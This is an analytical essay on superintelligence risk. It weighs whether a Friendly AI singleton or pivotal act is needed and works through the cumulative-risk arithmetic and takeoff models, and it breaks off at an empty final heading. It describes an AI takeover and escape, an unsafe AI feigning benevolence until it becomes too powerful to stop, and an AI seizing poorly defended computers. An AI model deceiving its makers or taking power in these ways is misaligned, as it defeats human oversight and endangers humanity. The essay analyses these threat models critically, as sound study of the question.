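# Whether a Friendly AI Singleton Is Needed to Prevent an Unfriendly Superintelligence, and Whether the Benefits of Superintelligence Justify Its Risks

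## What is meant by superintelligence, Friendly AI and a singleton

A superintelligence is an intellect that far outperforms the best human minds in practically every field. Nobody has built one yet, but philosophers and computer scientists have argued for about twenty-five years over what would follow if somebody did. Two claims recur in this debate. The first is that only a benevolent superintelligence with no rival, a "Friendly AI singleton", could prevent dangerous superintelligences from arising. The second is that the good a superintelligence could do, such as ending disease and ageing, makes it worth building despite a risk of human extinction. Most of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

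### Superintelligence

Bostrom, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), names scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among the fields in which a superintelligence must excel. It could run on any hardware, including a single computer, a network or cultured brain tissue. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, does not qualify, because it could only play chess. Bostrom also excludes corporations and the scientific community, although they achieve things that no single person could. Their parts are not integrated enough to form one intellect (nobody can hold a conversation with the scientific community), and individuals outperform them at many tasks.

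Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a weaker notion than superintelligence. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) use the term for an AI that handles most cognitive tasks at least as well as the ablest people. They suggest that a superintelligence might be as far above people as people are above frogs or fieldmice. They cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave even odds that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Forecast dates for AGI have since become much earlier, and many people now expect it within ten years.

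Experts disagree somewhat on how capable an AI must be to count as a superintelligence. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues write in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (2026) that the term can mean an AI that surpasses the brightest individual minds in all domains, or one that surpasses the combined intelligence of humanity. The difference matters for the first claim because an AI somewhat smarter than any one person might still lose a contest with several billion people who have armies, laboratories and lesser AIs, and then it could not stop anyone from building a rival.

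### Friendly AI, unfriendly AI and what is at stake

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a book-length design study, uses "Friendly AI", with a capital F to mark it as a term of art, for AI that makes real-world plans and whose actions benefit humans without harming them. The term refers to outward behaviour and does not assume that the AI would copy human friendship. It also applies at every level of power, so an AI that acts well as a city's traffic controller would have to act just as well if it ran a solar system.

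A Friendly AI must also stay Friendly, even though a superintelligence could rewrite itself. Bostrom considers this part elementary. Suppose an AI has the top goal X and could turn itself into something that pursues Y instead. It would judge that option by its current goal, and because a future self pursuing Y would bring about less X, it would leave its goal alone. The argument applies only to a machine with a definite top goal, which Bostrom recommended building for this reason, and it rules out only deliberate changes, not accidental ones. It is less reassuring today than it was in 2003, because deep learning, which as Rendall and colleagues note has dominated the field for at least a decade, produces systems by training them on data, without anyone writing in an explicit top goal.

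An unfriendly AI is one whose goals would lead it to harm or displace humanity, though it need not hate anyone. In Bostrom's best-known example, a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips turns first the Earth and then growing stretches of space into paperclip factories. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) gives an older example, in which programmers give a superintelligence a mathematical problem and it converts all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked.

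Alignment means that an AI pursues what its makers or humanity intend, and the word also covers the work of making it do so. An aligned AI may or may not be Friendly, depending on whose intentions it follows. Amadori and colleagues describe the alignment problem as ensuring that a superintelligence acts in accordance with its operators' goals. A machine could meet that standard while serving a dozen people at everyone else's expense, which Bostrom listed among the ways a project could fail. He wanted all humans, and probably many other sentient creatures, to have a significant share in the machine's beneficence.

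The stakes on both sides are existential risks, which Bostrom defines as threats that could annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A regime that could never fall or improve would meet the second condition even if it killed no one, so a singleton that turned out badly could be an existential catastrophe. A Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years would be horrible but would not qualify, because humanity could eventually recover.

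Bostrom also treats the probability in an existential risk as subjective. He counts the first atomic explosion as an existential risk at the time because some people feared it would ignite the atmosphere, although physics has since ruled that out. Estimates of the catastrophe probability, the chance that launching a superintelligence kills everyone (often written P(doom)), are subjective in the same way and vary widely. Amadori and colleagues reproduce estimates for extinction through loss of control that range from 0% for the AI researcher Yann LeCun to above 95% for Yudkowsky.

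### The singleton and its hard cases

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Among other powers, the agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

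"Highest level" means highest among all the agents that could interfere with one another. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent colonies on Mars, because the colonies would be within its reach but outside its control. Two governments so far apart in the universe that neither could ever affect the other could both be singletons.

An AI company that is a year ahead of its competitors fails the test more simply. However rich it grows, it lacks the first power as long as its competitors can keep working and catch up. It probably lacks the second too, since some government can tax it.

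The definition is looser about what counts as an agency. Bostrom imagines a moral code whose followers are supposed to favour one another. Once enough people accept it, and can monitor and enforce compliance, the holdouts have a selfish reason to join, and the code may become universal. If it is prescriptive enough to coordinate behaviour across the whole world, Bostrom counts the result as a singleton, though no one gives orders. He also counts a world where all advanced cultures converge on fundamentally the same values. These cases stretch the usual meaning of "decision-making agency", and they matter for the first claim because they would allow a singleton with no machine in charge.

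At the other extreme, a singleton could be a superintelligent machine that enforces a few background conditions, perhaps security and little else, and that people hardly notice in daily life. Yudkowsky had already described a similar machine called the "Sysop", short for system operator, an AI that acts as the operating system of the solar system. In his illustration, a citizen who dislikes interference can do anything with the matter he owns, but if he tries to make it into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house, he gets an "illegal operation" error. Such a machine doesn't collect taxes or redraw borders, but it still fits Bostrom's definition if the two powers are abilities that their holder may leave unused.

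### How it differs from a world government and from a decisive lead

A world government is only one type of singleton. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a Friendly superintelligence could all be singletons. A singleton could be as internally varied as a liberal democracy, with elected representatives setting its goals. For Bostrom, all singletons can solve global coordination problems such as arms races, where everyone would gain if all held back but no one can safely hold back alone. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, defines a singleton more briefly as internally coordinated and without opponents. A world government whose provinces could block its every decision would not be a singleton, even if it legally ruled the planet.

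People also confuse a singleton with a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough for its holder to achieve complete world domination. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) uses a stricter definition, which requires effective countermeasures against every possible move by the opponents. The advantage depends on the holder's circumstances. According to the EA Forum's entry on *decisive strategic advantage*, a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now.

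The holder of such an advantage may decline to use it. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons for four years after 1945 and did not use it to rule the world, though its small stock of bombs may never have been a decisive advantage. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* reports Bostrom's view that many of the factors that restrain humans in this position would not apply to an artificial system. For example, people hesitate to stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it.

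Amadori and colleagues describe how a decisive advantage might lead to a singleton. The first developer of superintelligence uses threats or military action to stop all other AI programmes. Stopping them would be a pivotal act, meaning a single act, usually done with a powerful AI, that takes the world out of danger from unfriendly AI. An AI that performed one such act and then waited for instructions would not become a singleton just by doing so. A singleton could also arise without anyone ever holding a decisive advantage, if states joined a federation one by one or a moral code spread by consent.

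A superintelligence could also hold a decisive advantage itself. Rendall and colleagues write that a state with such an advantage could turn international relations from anarchy into hierarchy, and that a superintelligence that escaped human control "might itself become the hierarch".

### Goals and power

Friendliness concerns an AI's goals, and being a singleton concerns its power. Either can occur without the other.

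The Sysop is a Friendly singleton. A paperclip maker that has overcome all resistance is also a singleton, and the abilities that would make the Sysop a good guardian would make the paperclip maker impossible to remove. Bostrom thought it quite possible that the first superintelligence would be "unrivalled", able to thwart any attempt to stop it from achieving its top goal, whatever that goal was. He therefore insisted on getting the goal right beforehand.

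Friendly AIs without supreme power are easier to picture from present experience. Yudkowsky sketches a society in which AIs of roughly human ability hold ordinary jobs. One works enthusiastically on defences against dangerous nanotechnology but refuses to develop nanotechnological weapons. Another, at an advertising firm, refuses to target banner ads for cigarette companies. These AIs influence the world as colleagues and advisers do, and their position would not let them shut down a hostile superintelligence.

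An unfriendly AI can also do terrible damage without ruling the world. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, observes that an AI which turns on its creators may not want to take over the world. It might only want to act independently and defeat takeover attempts by stronger AIs. Sotala calls enough power to pose a catastrophic risk to society a "major strategic advantage", and his example is an AI that acts too early and kills hundreds of millions of people. Such an AI would be part of a multipolar world, in which there are several top-level powers or AIs and none can overrule the rest.

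Yudkowsky said explicitly that Friendliness does not determine how much power an AI should take. He expected a Friendly superintelligence to become a Sysop, but he called this a prediction about consequences. He wrote that if no single entity can in fact be trusted with power, a Friendly AI would favour many independent civilisations. The case for a Friendly singleton therefore needs premises about how the world works as well as the premise that the AI means well.

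### The singleton hypothesis

In his note, Bostrom also put forward the singleton hypothesis, that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton. He called the question open but thought the hypothesis "more likely true than not".

He notes that human societies have grown from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms, city-states and nation states to multinational bodies, and that extrapolating this trend leads to a singleton. Better surveillance, reliable lie detection, mind control, faster communication and AI might help bring one about, although he concedes that cryptography could work against singletons that depend on strong central control. An agency with a decisive lead in AI or molecular nanotechnology could keep others from catching up. Support for a singleton might also build slowly as coordination problems became more visible, or suddenly after a catastrophe,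 as the League of Nations and the United Nations each followed a world war. A singleton with good enough security technology might last forever.

The historical trend is the weakest of these reasons. Empires have broken up as well as formed, decolonisation multiplied the number of sovereign states, and neither the League of Nations nor the United Nations came close to having Bostrom's first power. The case for the hypothesis depends more on permanence than his brief treatment suggests. If a singleton has a 5% chance of forming in any century and never dissolves once formed, the chance that one exists after *n* centuries is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is about 40% after ten centuries and 64% after twenty. This assumes that civilisation survives and does not first scatter beyond the reach of any single power. The chance within the first century is still only 5%, so the hypothesis implies little about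 the near future.

The singleton hypothesis also does not imply that the singleton will be an AI, or a good one. Bostrom allows for good, bad and neutral singletons, so someone can accept the hypothesis and still fear the outcome. He warns that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it.

### Two separate questions

The first claim is about whether a Friendly AI singleton is necessary to prevent an unfriendly superintelligence, or whether something else could do it, such as governments acting together or a balance among many AIs. The second is a value judgment about whether the benefits of superintelligence justify its risks. That depends on how large the benefits are, how likely a catastrophe is, and whose interests count. The person-affecting view counts only people who exist now, some of whom superintelligence might save from dying of old age. The impersonal view also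 counts everyone who might live in the future, none of whom would live if humanity went extinct.

The answer to one question does not determine the answer to the other. A person might believe that only a Friendly singleton could permanently prevent unfriendly superintelligence, but also that the odds of getting its goals right are so poor that humanity should delay the attempt for as long as possible. Another might expect several superintelligences, restrained by law and by each other, to deliver the cures, and think this benefit justifies the remaining danger even without a singleton.

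The answer to one question can still affect the answer to the other. Bostrom argued in 2003 that if superintelligence is feasible, someone will probably develop it eventually, and that it could help with other existential risks. He concluded that building it "with great care, as soon as possible" seemed to minimise the overall risk. On that reasoning, not building it also carries risk. Anyone who also believes that only a singleton can prevent unfriendly superintelligence must weigh the risk of a careful launch against the risk that waiting leads to a careless one.

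## The argument that a Friendly AI singleton is needed

The belief that only a Friendly singleton can prevent unfriendly superintelligence comes mainly from Yudkowsky, who developed the argument between 2001 and 2022. Over that time he reduced what he wanted the machine to do, from overseeing the whole solar system to carrying out a single large task, but his reasons changed much less.

### The Sysop Scenario

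In *Creating Friendly AI*, where he introduced the Sysop, Yudkowsky starts from what he calls the Transition Guide, a Friendly AI that has surpassed human intelligence and must work out how much of the future it should decide. He expected it to develop nanotechnology as quickly as it could and turn itself into a Sysop. It would then offer everyone alive a choice between staying on Earth and becoming an "upload", a mind running on a computer, with a six-billionth share of the solar system as property.

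Yudkowsky justifies the Sysop by describing a world without one, taken from Greg Egan's science-fiction novel *Diaspora*. Most people in the novel are uploads who live in "polises", computer communities that may be a few metres across and hold trillions of minds. The polises are at peace, and Yudkowsky thinks the novel never explains why, even though one aggressor is enough to start a war. He imagines every new superhuman AI founding a polis on whatever principles its makers prefer. The first fourteen are twelve good AIs and two "evil solipsists", but the fifteenth is an "evil aggressor" that devours everyone who is not already behind another superintelligence's defences. He compares this to turning over playing cards until the ace of spades appears.

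Yudkowsky concedes that defence might beat attack at the limits of technology. That would remove the danger of conquest, but it would also let the rulers of a sealed polis create and torture trillions of conscious victims, and nobody outside could intervene. He calls this the "hell polis" problem. A Sysop running underneath every community would prevent both conquest and torture, because it would refuse to execute either. He adds that he would lose his reason for expecting a Sysop if someone showed that neither problem existed, or that a Sysop would not help.

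A hell polis would be appalling, but it would not threaten anyone outside it, so it is no reason to think that humanity as a whole needs a singleton to survive. The aggressor is a reason to think so only if attack beats defence. Yudkowsky wrote in 2001 that this question "could go either way".

### Three kinds of strategy

In a chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Yudkowsky made the argument more general by sorting strategies for reducing a risk by how many people have to cooperate. A unanimous strategy fails if even one person or a small group defects. A majoritarian strategy requires most members of a large group, such as a country's voters or the states in the United Nations, to act in a certain way. A local strategy requires only enough talent, will and money in one place to complete a specific task. He thought unanimous strategies were unworkable, and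 majoritarian ones were possible but would take decades and a good deal of luck. He thought local strategies were usually the most plausible, since raising a hundred million dollars is hard but much easier than changing world politics.

The kind of strategy that would work for AI depends on the balance of power between AIs, and the chapter describes four possibilities.

| Balance of power | What humanity needs | Strategy |
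|---|---|---|
| The first AI cannot cause a global catastrophe alone, and a majority of Friendly AIs can protect people from a few unfriendly ones | Most AIs are Friendly | Majoritarian |
| The first AI cannot cause a global catastrophe alone, and one Friendly AI working with human institutions can fend off any number of unfriendly ones | At least one AI is Friendly | Local and fairly easy |
| The first AI past some threshold can wipe out humanity if it is unfriendly, and can protect humanity from all later AIs if it is Friendly | The first AI is Friendly | Local and extremely hard |
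| One unfriendly AI can destroy humanity despite the efforts of Friendly ones, and no AI can stop people from building more | Every AI is Friendly, for ever | Unanimous and impossible |

The singleton argument applies only if the first AI past the threshold determines the outcome. If a majority of Friendly AIs can keep order, or if one Friendly AI and the police can, no singleton is needed. If no AI can stop people from building more AIs, an AI singleton is impossible and, in Yudkowsky's words, "we are doomed". He considered this last case unlikely. He also pointed out that AIs designed never to grow beyond a fixed level do not help if they can neither defeat AIs without such a limit nor prevent them from arising.

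The technology determines which balance holds, and Yudkowsky said that people can no more choose it than they can choose the speed of light. He thought sudden jumps in intelligence were likely, which would favour the first AI, but he admitted that he could not calculate this. His better reason for planning around the hard case was that an AI that stays Friendly under extreme conditions should stay Friendly under mild ones, just as a bridge that can carry trucks can also carry cars. He wrote that if the jumps never came, it should be possible to switch to making a majority of AIs Friendly.

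That is a sensible reason to prepare for the hard case, but it does not show that we face it. People who repeat the argument often leave out Yudkowsky's "if", which turns a conservative design assumption into a claim that a singleton is necessary.

### The five premises

The argument can be reconstructed as follows:

1. Many groups will eventually be able to build a superintelligence.
2. Some of them would build an unfriendly one.
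3. One unfriendly superintelligence is enough for a catastrophe, even if Friendly ones exist.
4. Human institutions cannot prevent this indefinitely.
5. A Friendly AI that comes first can.

Therefore, humanity needs a Friendly AI that comes first and keeps the power to stop the others.

Yudkowsky supports the premise that many groups could build a superintelligence by pointing to the falling cost of computation. He argues that more computing power reduces how much a builder needs to understand but does nothing to make the result Friendly. He jokingly proposes a "Moore's Law of Mad Science", under which the minimum IQ necessary to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months. MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*, last updated in 2013, makes a similar point against locking a superintelligence in a box. It argues that once one laboratory has succeeded, others will be "only weeks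 or decades away", and that nobody can hope to contain every superintelligence that hundreds of people build for hundreds of purposes.

"Weeks or decades" is a wide range. A gap of a few weeks would leave the world no time to adapt between one superintelligence and the next, while a few decades would give governments time to write treaties and researchers time to learn from the first machine. Hardware cost also matters, because only a few companies and states could afford a superintelligence that needs an enormous data centre, and a government can find a data centre. But the premise is about what happens "eventually", so it fails only if the cost stops falling while it is still high.

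The premise that **some superintelligences would be unfriendly** does not require malice. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) point out in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that humans need scarce resources, such as energy, to survive, and that a superintelligence with almost any goal could find other uses for them. They add that an unsafe AI might imitate benevolence until it was powerful, because it could not pursue its goal if its makers destroyed it. If they are right, a project could test its AI carefully and still build an unfriendly one without suspecting it.

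MIRI also gives examples of goals that sound safe but are not. A machine told to maximise human happiness might rewire people so that they are happiest sitting in jars. A machine that learns morality from examples might pick up the wrong pattern, like the image classifier in a well-known parable that seemed to recognise camouflaged tanks but had only learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. It would be surprising if many projects, with different aims and levels of care, all avoided such mistakes. This premise is probably the most secure of the five, at least until someone finds an alignment method so reliable and cheap that even careless builders use it.

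In Bostrom and Cirkovic's volume, Yudkowsky infers from history that building a weapon usually takes less sophistication than defending against it. Guns came centuries before bulletproof vests, and armies used smallpox as a weapon before anyone had a vaccine. There is still no shield that stops a nuclear explosion, so states rely on the threat of retaliation. These examples show that defence often arrives late, but not that it loses in the end. The smallpox case arguably points the other way, since vaccination eventually eradicated the disease.

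The argument assumes both that a lone unfriendly superintelligence could destroy humanity even if Friendly ones existed, and that a single Friendly one could guarantee safety. These claims are compatible only because stopping a project before it succeeds is easier than fighting the superintelligence it produces. The Friendly AI would therefore need a head start and a way to monitor every laboratory. Several Friendly AIs of equal rank, each responsible for its own territory, would have neither.

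**Institutions fail eventually.** Yudkowsky argues that stopping a technology altogether tends to require unanimity, because one defector can undo everyone else's work. Yudkowsky and colleagues add that a restrictive global treaty on AI would be hard to enforce, because AI's benefits and the competitive advantage it offers would give every party a strong motive to cheat.

The argument depends heavily on the word "indefinitely". Yudkowsky compares humanity to a person who does not age but can still die in an accident. Such a person could not safely cross a road if they wanted to live a million years. For an even chance of lasting that long, they would have to keep their risk of death to about one in 1.4 million per year. Human institutions have never been that reliable. The United States and the Soviet Union avoided nuclear war, but they came close during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962.

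In 2001 Yudkowsky also warned against relying entirely on avoiding the danger. He argued that people who find all existential risks equally unacceptable may prefer a plan with a 5% chance of avoiding danger and a 95% chance of facing a 90% risk to a plan with a definite 20% risk, even though the first plan ends in disaster 85.5% of the time. This argument counts against a ban on AI only if the ban is that unlikely to succeed and the alternative is that much safer. Yudkowsky has since called for an international ban, with his MIRI colleague Nate Soares.

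**A Friendly AI can prevent it.** This claim relies on the first-mover effect, the idea that the first mind to cross some threshold of ability can shape everything that follows. *Summary of “AGI Ruin”*, a reader's digest of a later Yudkowsky essay, says that preventing further AGIs would take coordination that people find very difficult, but that an AGI would probably be intelligent enough to manage.

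An unfriendly singleton could keep rivals from arising just as effectively, but it would be the catastrophe the plan is meant to prevent. The plan therefore depends on building a friendly singleton on the first attempt and, in Yudkowsky's words, doing so "before anyone else builds AI to a lower standard".

The institute's introductory documents were more cautious than this reconstruction. Yudkowsky and colleagues call Friendly AI their primary approach, but they also recommend work on brain emulation, risk models and international cooperation. They do not say that a Friendly AI would stop everyone else from building their own. MIRI says rival superintelligences will follow the first but does not conclude that a singleton must prevent them.

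### The arithmetic of repeated risk

To put the card-turning image mathematically, suppose that *n* projects each launch a superintelligence and that each independently has a chance *p* of causing a catastrophe nobody survives. The chance that humanity survives them all is (1 − p)ⁿ. If *p* is 5%, that chance falls below 50% at the fourteenth project and is about 36% after 20 projects and 8% after 50. For a 90% chance of surviving 50 projects, each could carry a risk of at most about 0.2%.

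The image slightly overstates the danger. Anyone who turns over all 52 cards in a pack will find the ace of spades, but if 52 projects each had an independent one-in-52 chance of disaster, humanity would have a 36% chance of avoiding disaster altogether.

A more important weakness is that the formula assumes the projects are independent and equally risky. Real projects copy each other's methods, learn from each other's mistakes and may have to deal with AIs that already exist. The table shows how the chance of survival changes under different assumptions, all of which give the first project a 5% risk.

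| Assumption about later projects | After 1 project | After 20 | After 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each has an independent 5% risk | 95% | 36% | 8% |
| All share one fate: either every project is safe or every one is deadly | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| All use one method, which is equally likely to carry no risk or a 10% risk per project | 95% | 56% | 50% |
| The risk halves with each project | 95% | 90% | 90% |
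| The risk of project number *i* is 5% divided by *i* | 95% | 83% | 80% |
| Existing AIs stop nine in ten of the later catastrophes | 95% | 86% | 74% |

Many projects are more likely to all avoid catastrophe if their risks of failure are correlated, because the failures are then concentrated in the same possible worlds. If every project depends on the same method and that method is sound, the fiftieth launch is as safe as the first. If the method is unsound, the first launch may already be fatal, and an AI built with it to guard against the others would be no safer than they are.

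When risks fall over time, long-run survival depends on how fast they fall. The chance of surviving all future projects is above zero only if their risks add up to a finite number. Risks that halve each time meet this condition, since 5% plus 2.5% plus 1.25% and so on adds up to 10%. If the risk of the *i*-th project is instead 5% divided by *i*, the sum is infinite, and a catastrophe is certain if the projects never end. But this certainty hardly matters in practice, because humanity would still have about a 49% chance of surviving the first million projects.

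Yudkowsky's account of the majoritarian strategy, in Bostrom and Cirkovic's volume, gives a reason to expect risks to fall. As long as someone knows how to build a stable Friendly AI, he wrote, researchers will learn from each other's successes and repeat them. But his law of mad science suggests that if superintelligence gets cheaper, less careful people will be able to build it, and the risk per project could rise above 5%. Nobody has data to settle which effect is larger.

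The table also shows how much a singleton would improve the chance of survival. If the first project produced a Friendly singleton, no dangerous later project would run, and the chance of survival would stay at 95%. If the risks are independent, that is 59 percentage points higher than in a world with 20 projects. If the risk halves with each project, the gain is only about 5 points, and if all projects succeed or fail together, there is no gain.

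Building a machine to hold power over everything might also be riskier than building an ordinary one. The attempt improves on a world of 20 projects only if its chance of ending in catastrophe is below 64% when the projects' risks are independent, or below about 10% when the risk halves with each successive project. People who disagree about whether to attempt a Friendly singleton may therefore agree about how dangerous the attempt is and differ only over what would happen without it.

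### From a singleton to a pivotal act

Yudkowsky later proposed something less ambitious than a Sysop. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Dai (2025) distinguishes two plans. Around 2013, MIRI planned to build a "sovereign" Friendly AI that would reshape the world on its own judgment. A later plan was to build a "task AI" that would carry out one limited job, which was to perform a pivotal act.

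The term's exact definition comes from *Pivotal act*, an entry on the explanatory website Arbital, which applies it to actions that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". At first, "pivotal" also covered disasters on the same scale. The entry now uses "pivotal act" only for good outcomes and "existential catastrophe" for bad ones, and calls both astronomically significant events. According to *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, a post on the rationalist forum LessWrong, the entry dates from 2015, but the term spread widely only after MIRI released a series of conversations in 2021. Most people picked it up from context without reading the definition.

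Arbital calls "pivotal" a "guarded" term, meaning one that people will be tempted to stretch. Someone whose favourite project matters less than they had hoped can always argue that it contributes a little to a good future. In the entry's examples, a machine that proves theorems in standard set theory does not qualify, because it would help mathematics, and mathematics might help alignment research, but it would be one contribution among many. A machine that turned human researchers into uploads would qualify if nobody else could do it, because the uploads could then spend the equivalent of decades or centuries on alignment without rushing. Delaying AGI by a few years is not in itself pivotal.

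The definition concerns the size of the effect and does not mention stopping anyone. The uploaded researchers would not prevent any laboratory from working. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) uses the term more narrowly, for a large task that prevents other people from building an AGI that destroys the world. Yudkowsky would accept a powerful AGI that performed such a task if it had a less than 50% chance of killing over a billion people. He thought that nearly all the difficulty lay in making an AGI less than certain to kill everyone, and that anyone who managed that could probably reduce the risk to under 5% with slightly more effort.

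Accepting such an offer makes sense only for someone whose estimates are close to the first row of the table, or worse, and who expects near-certain ruin if they refuse. Someone who expects the risk to halve with each project should refuse it.

### Where the conclusion goes further than the premises

Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. The premises show that a Friendly AI would be enough to prevent the catastrophe and that human institutions alone would not. To show that a Friendly AI is necessary, one would also have to rule out every alternative, including institutions that use weaker AIs to detect forbidden projects, defences that could survive an attack, and people who have enhanced their own intelligence. Yudkowsky discusses enhancement in Bostrom and Cirkovic's volume and writes that it is "not necessarily safer, or easier, than Friendly AI". That is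 a fair reason not to rely on enhancement, but it does not rule it out. He also says that a Friendly first AI might find "some other creative way" to keep humanity alive, which need not involve suppressing its rivals.

One reader of *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* remarked that people mostly don't make complex systems safer through heroic changes. Another replied that AGI destroys the world by default and has no close historical precedent, and that general observations about complex systems are weak evidence about it. The first reader answered with the example of a nuclear power station, where safety comes mostly from many layers of protection and only rarely from a heroic intervention. The second reader is right that precedent cannot settle the matter, but even if ruin is the default, many smaller measures together might avert it. Critch (2022), in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal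 processes*, agrees that humanity must make a large change of course but denies that a single agent has to bring it about.

Another gap in the argument is that temporary prevention might be enough. The fourth premise is that institutions cannot hold out indefinitely, which leaves open that they could hold out for fifty years. That might be long enough to solve alignment, which would reduce the risk from later projects and make the calculated cumulative risk much lower. The pause would only have to last until something better was ready.

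The same distinction raises a problem for pivotal acts. The usual illustration is an AI that destroys the world's GPUs, the specialised chips on which AI runs. Dai objects that everyone would start building new chips the next day and the race would resume. He notes that Yudkowsky had a different task in mind, but suspects that it has similar problems. A commenter on *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* argues that a delay can be pivotal if it comes with a plan for using the time. For example, a six-year delay is enough if a second project will secure the future within that time.

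So a single act gives lasting safety in one of two ways. It can delay the danger until something else removes it, in which case no singleton is necessary. Or the AI can keep watch and repeat the act whenever someone starts again, which makes it effectively a singleton. Yudkowsky's premises favour the second way only if the danger is permanent, meaning that some builders would still make unfriendly AIs after the world had learned how to make Friendly ones. Malicious or reckless builders might. His majoritarian and first-mover cases differ on whether they could do so undetected in a world already full of capable Friendly AIs.

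Finally, the premises do not show that the singleton must be an AI. They require some agency that can find and stop every dangerous project, and under Bostrom's definition this could be a world government or a moral code that everyone enforces. Yudkowsky's objection that one defector defeats a unanimous strategy does not apply to a government that can catch every defector, because such a government does not depend on unanimous consent. The fourth premise would have to cover this case too, but the evidence for that premise comes from treaties between sovereign states that could withdraw, which a singleton would not allow.

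The agency might not have to be a full singleton. Bostrom's definition includes effective control over matters such as taxation and territory, while solving the aggressor problem requires only control over the building of superintelligence. An agency with that power alone could leave the rest of politics alone, but it would have difficulty keeping control, because a state with larger armies could ignore its inspectors. To be sure of always enforcing its decisions, it would need the power to override any state on the subject that the strongest states care about most.

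## Whether the first superintelligence could stop all others

A Friendly AI that comes first can protect humanity from later AIs only if it can stop them before they become as strong as it is. That depends on how far ahead its makers are and how fast the AI improves itself. A year's lead gives a company a modest advantage if AI improves slowly, but an overwhelming one if a year is long enough to turn a roughly human-level AI into a superintelligence.

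### Leads in time and leads in ability

The "takeoff" is the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence. Suppose a leader and a follower go through it along the same path, the follower is *L* months behind, and ability doubles every *d* months. The leader is then always 2^(L/d) times as able as the follower. If stopping the follower requires the leader to be *R* times as able, the leader needs a lead of at least d × log₂R months.

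Nobody knows what *R* is. If it were 1,000, the leader would have to be ten doublings ahead, which is ten years if ability doubles annually and ten weeks if it doubles weekly.

The figure also depends on what the leader has to do. Breaking into a rival's computers and ruining its training run might require only a small advantage. The Stuxnet worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked uranium centrifuges in Iran although neither country controlled Iran. Defeating the combined armies of everyone who might come to a rival's defence would require a far larger advantage.

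Growth need not be steady either. A simple model is dA/dt = cAᵏ, where *A* is ability, *c* is a constant and *k* measures how strongly ability helps to produce more ability. When *k* is 1, growth is exponential and the ratio of the leader's ability to the follower's stays the same. When *k* is below 1, improvements get harder to find faster than the AI gets better at finding them, and the ratio shrinks towards 1 even if the follower stays just as many days behind. When *k* is above 1, ability in the model reaches infinity in a finite time, and just before then even a tiny head start becomes an enormous advantage. Most disagreement about the first-mover effect is about *k* and whether a follower can learn enough from the leader to shorten the lag.

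### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about this on a blog in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the exchange. "Foom" is their word for an AI that improves its own abilities very quickly.

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool. Some tools help people improve other tools, sometimes in a loop where A helps improve B, B helps improve C, and C helps improve A. When the loop is short and the help is strong, all the tools improve together in a "storm". UberTool plans to start such a storm in private, keep its main improvements to itself, and emerge only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working. He wrote that storms usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in human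 history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

Hanson thought the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying UberTool's approach. In 1962 Engelbart saw that computers could help people build better computer tools. His team spent years doing that, and in 1968 it showed a thousand professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Yet the team never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have saved it. He thought most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users. He asked why a small team of AI minds, or a single mind, should succeed where UberTool would fail.

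Hanson also said that the gap between the best competitor and the rest widens when past wins make future wins easier, or when quality depends on a few crucial design choices. It narrows when competitors buy inputs from one another, share standards, or can find out what the others are doing. The form of life that now covers the Earth seems to have eliminated every other form. Farming and industry spread their gains much more evenly, which Hanson attributed mainly to information leaking more easily.

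Yudkowsky agreed with every item on the list but thought it lacked the most important one, which he called "recursivity". This is the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He used it to explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. A mouse helps a programmer work a little faster without changing the programmer's brain, whereas an AI that improves its own program changes the thing that makes the improvements. He added that AI projects with conflicting values would share less than Engelbart shared with his fellow scientists, and that the first AI to seize the internet's poorly defended computers could then defend them against other AIs.

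Hanson was not persuaded. He was not sure he understood recursivity, and he saw no more cumulative advantage in AIs than in human teams with tools.

The history of AI since 2008 partly supports both Yudkowsky and Hanson. Yudkowsky was right that a few general ideas can matter enormously. The transformer, a single network design, underlies nearly all current language models. But Google's researchers published it in 2017 and competitors adopted it, the kind of leak Hanson had in mind. Today's models also depend on huge bodies of human writing and on large teams that make many small improvements. None of this tests recursivity, because until very recently people made almost all the improvements.

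### The gaps between developers in late 2026

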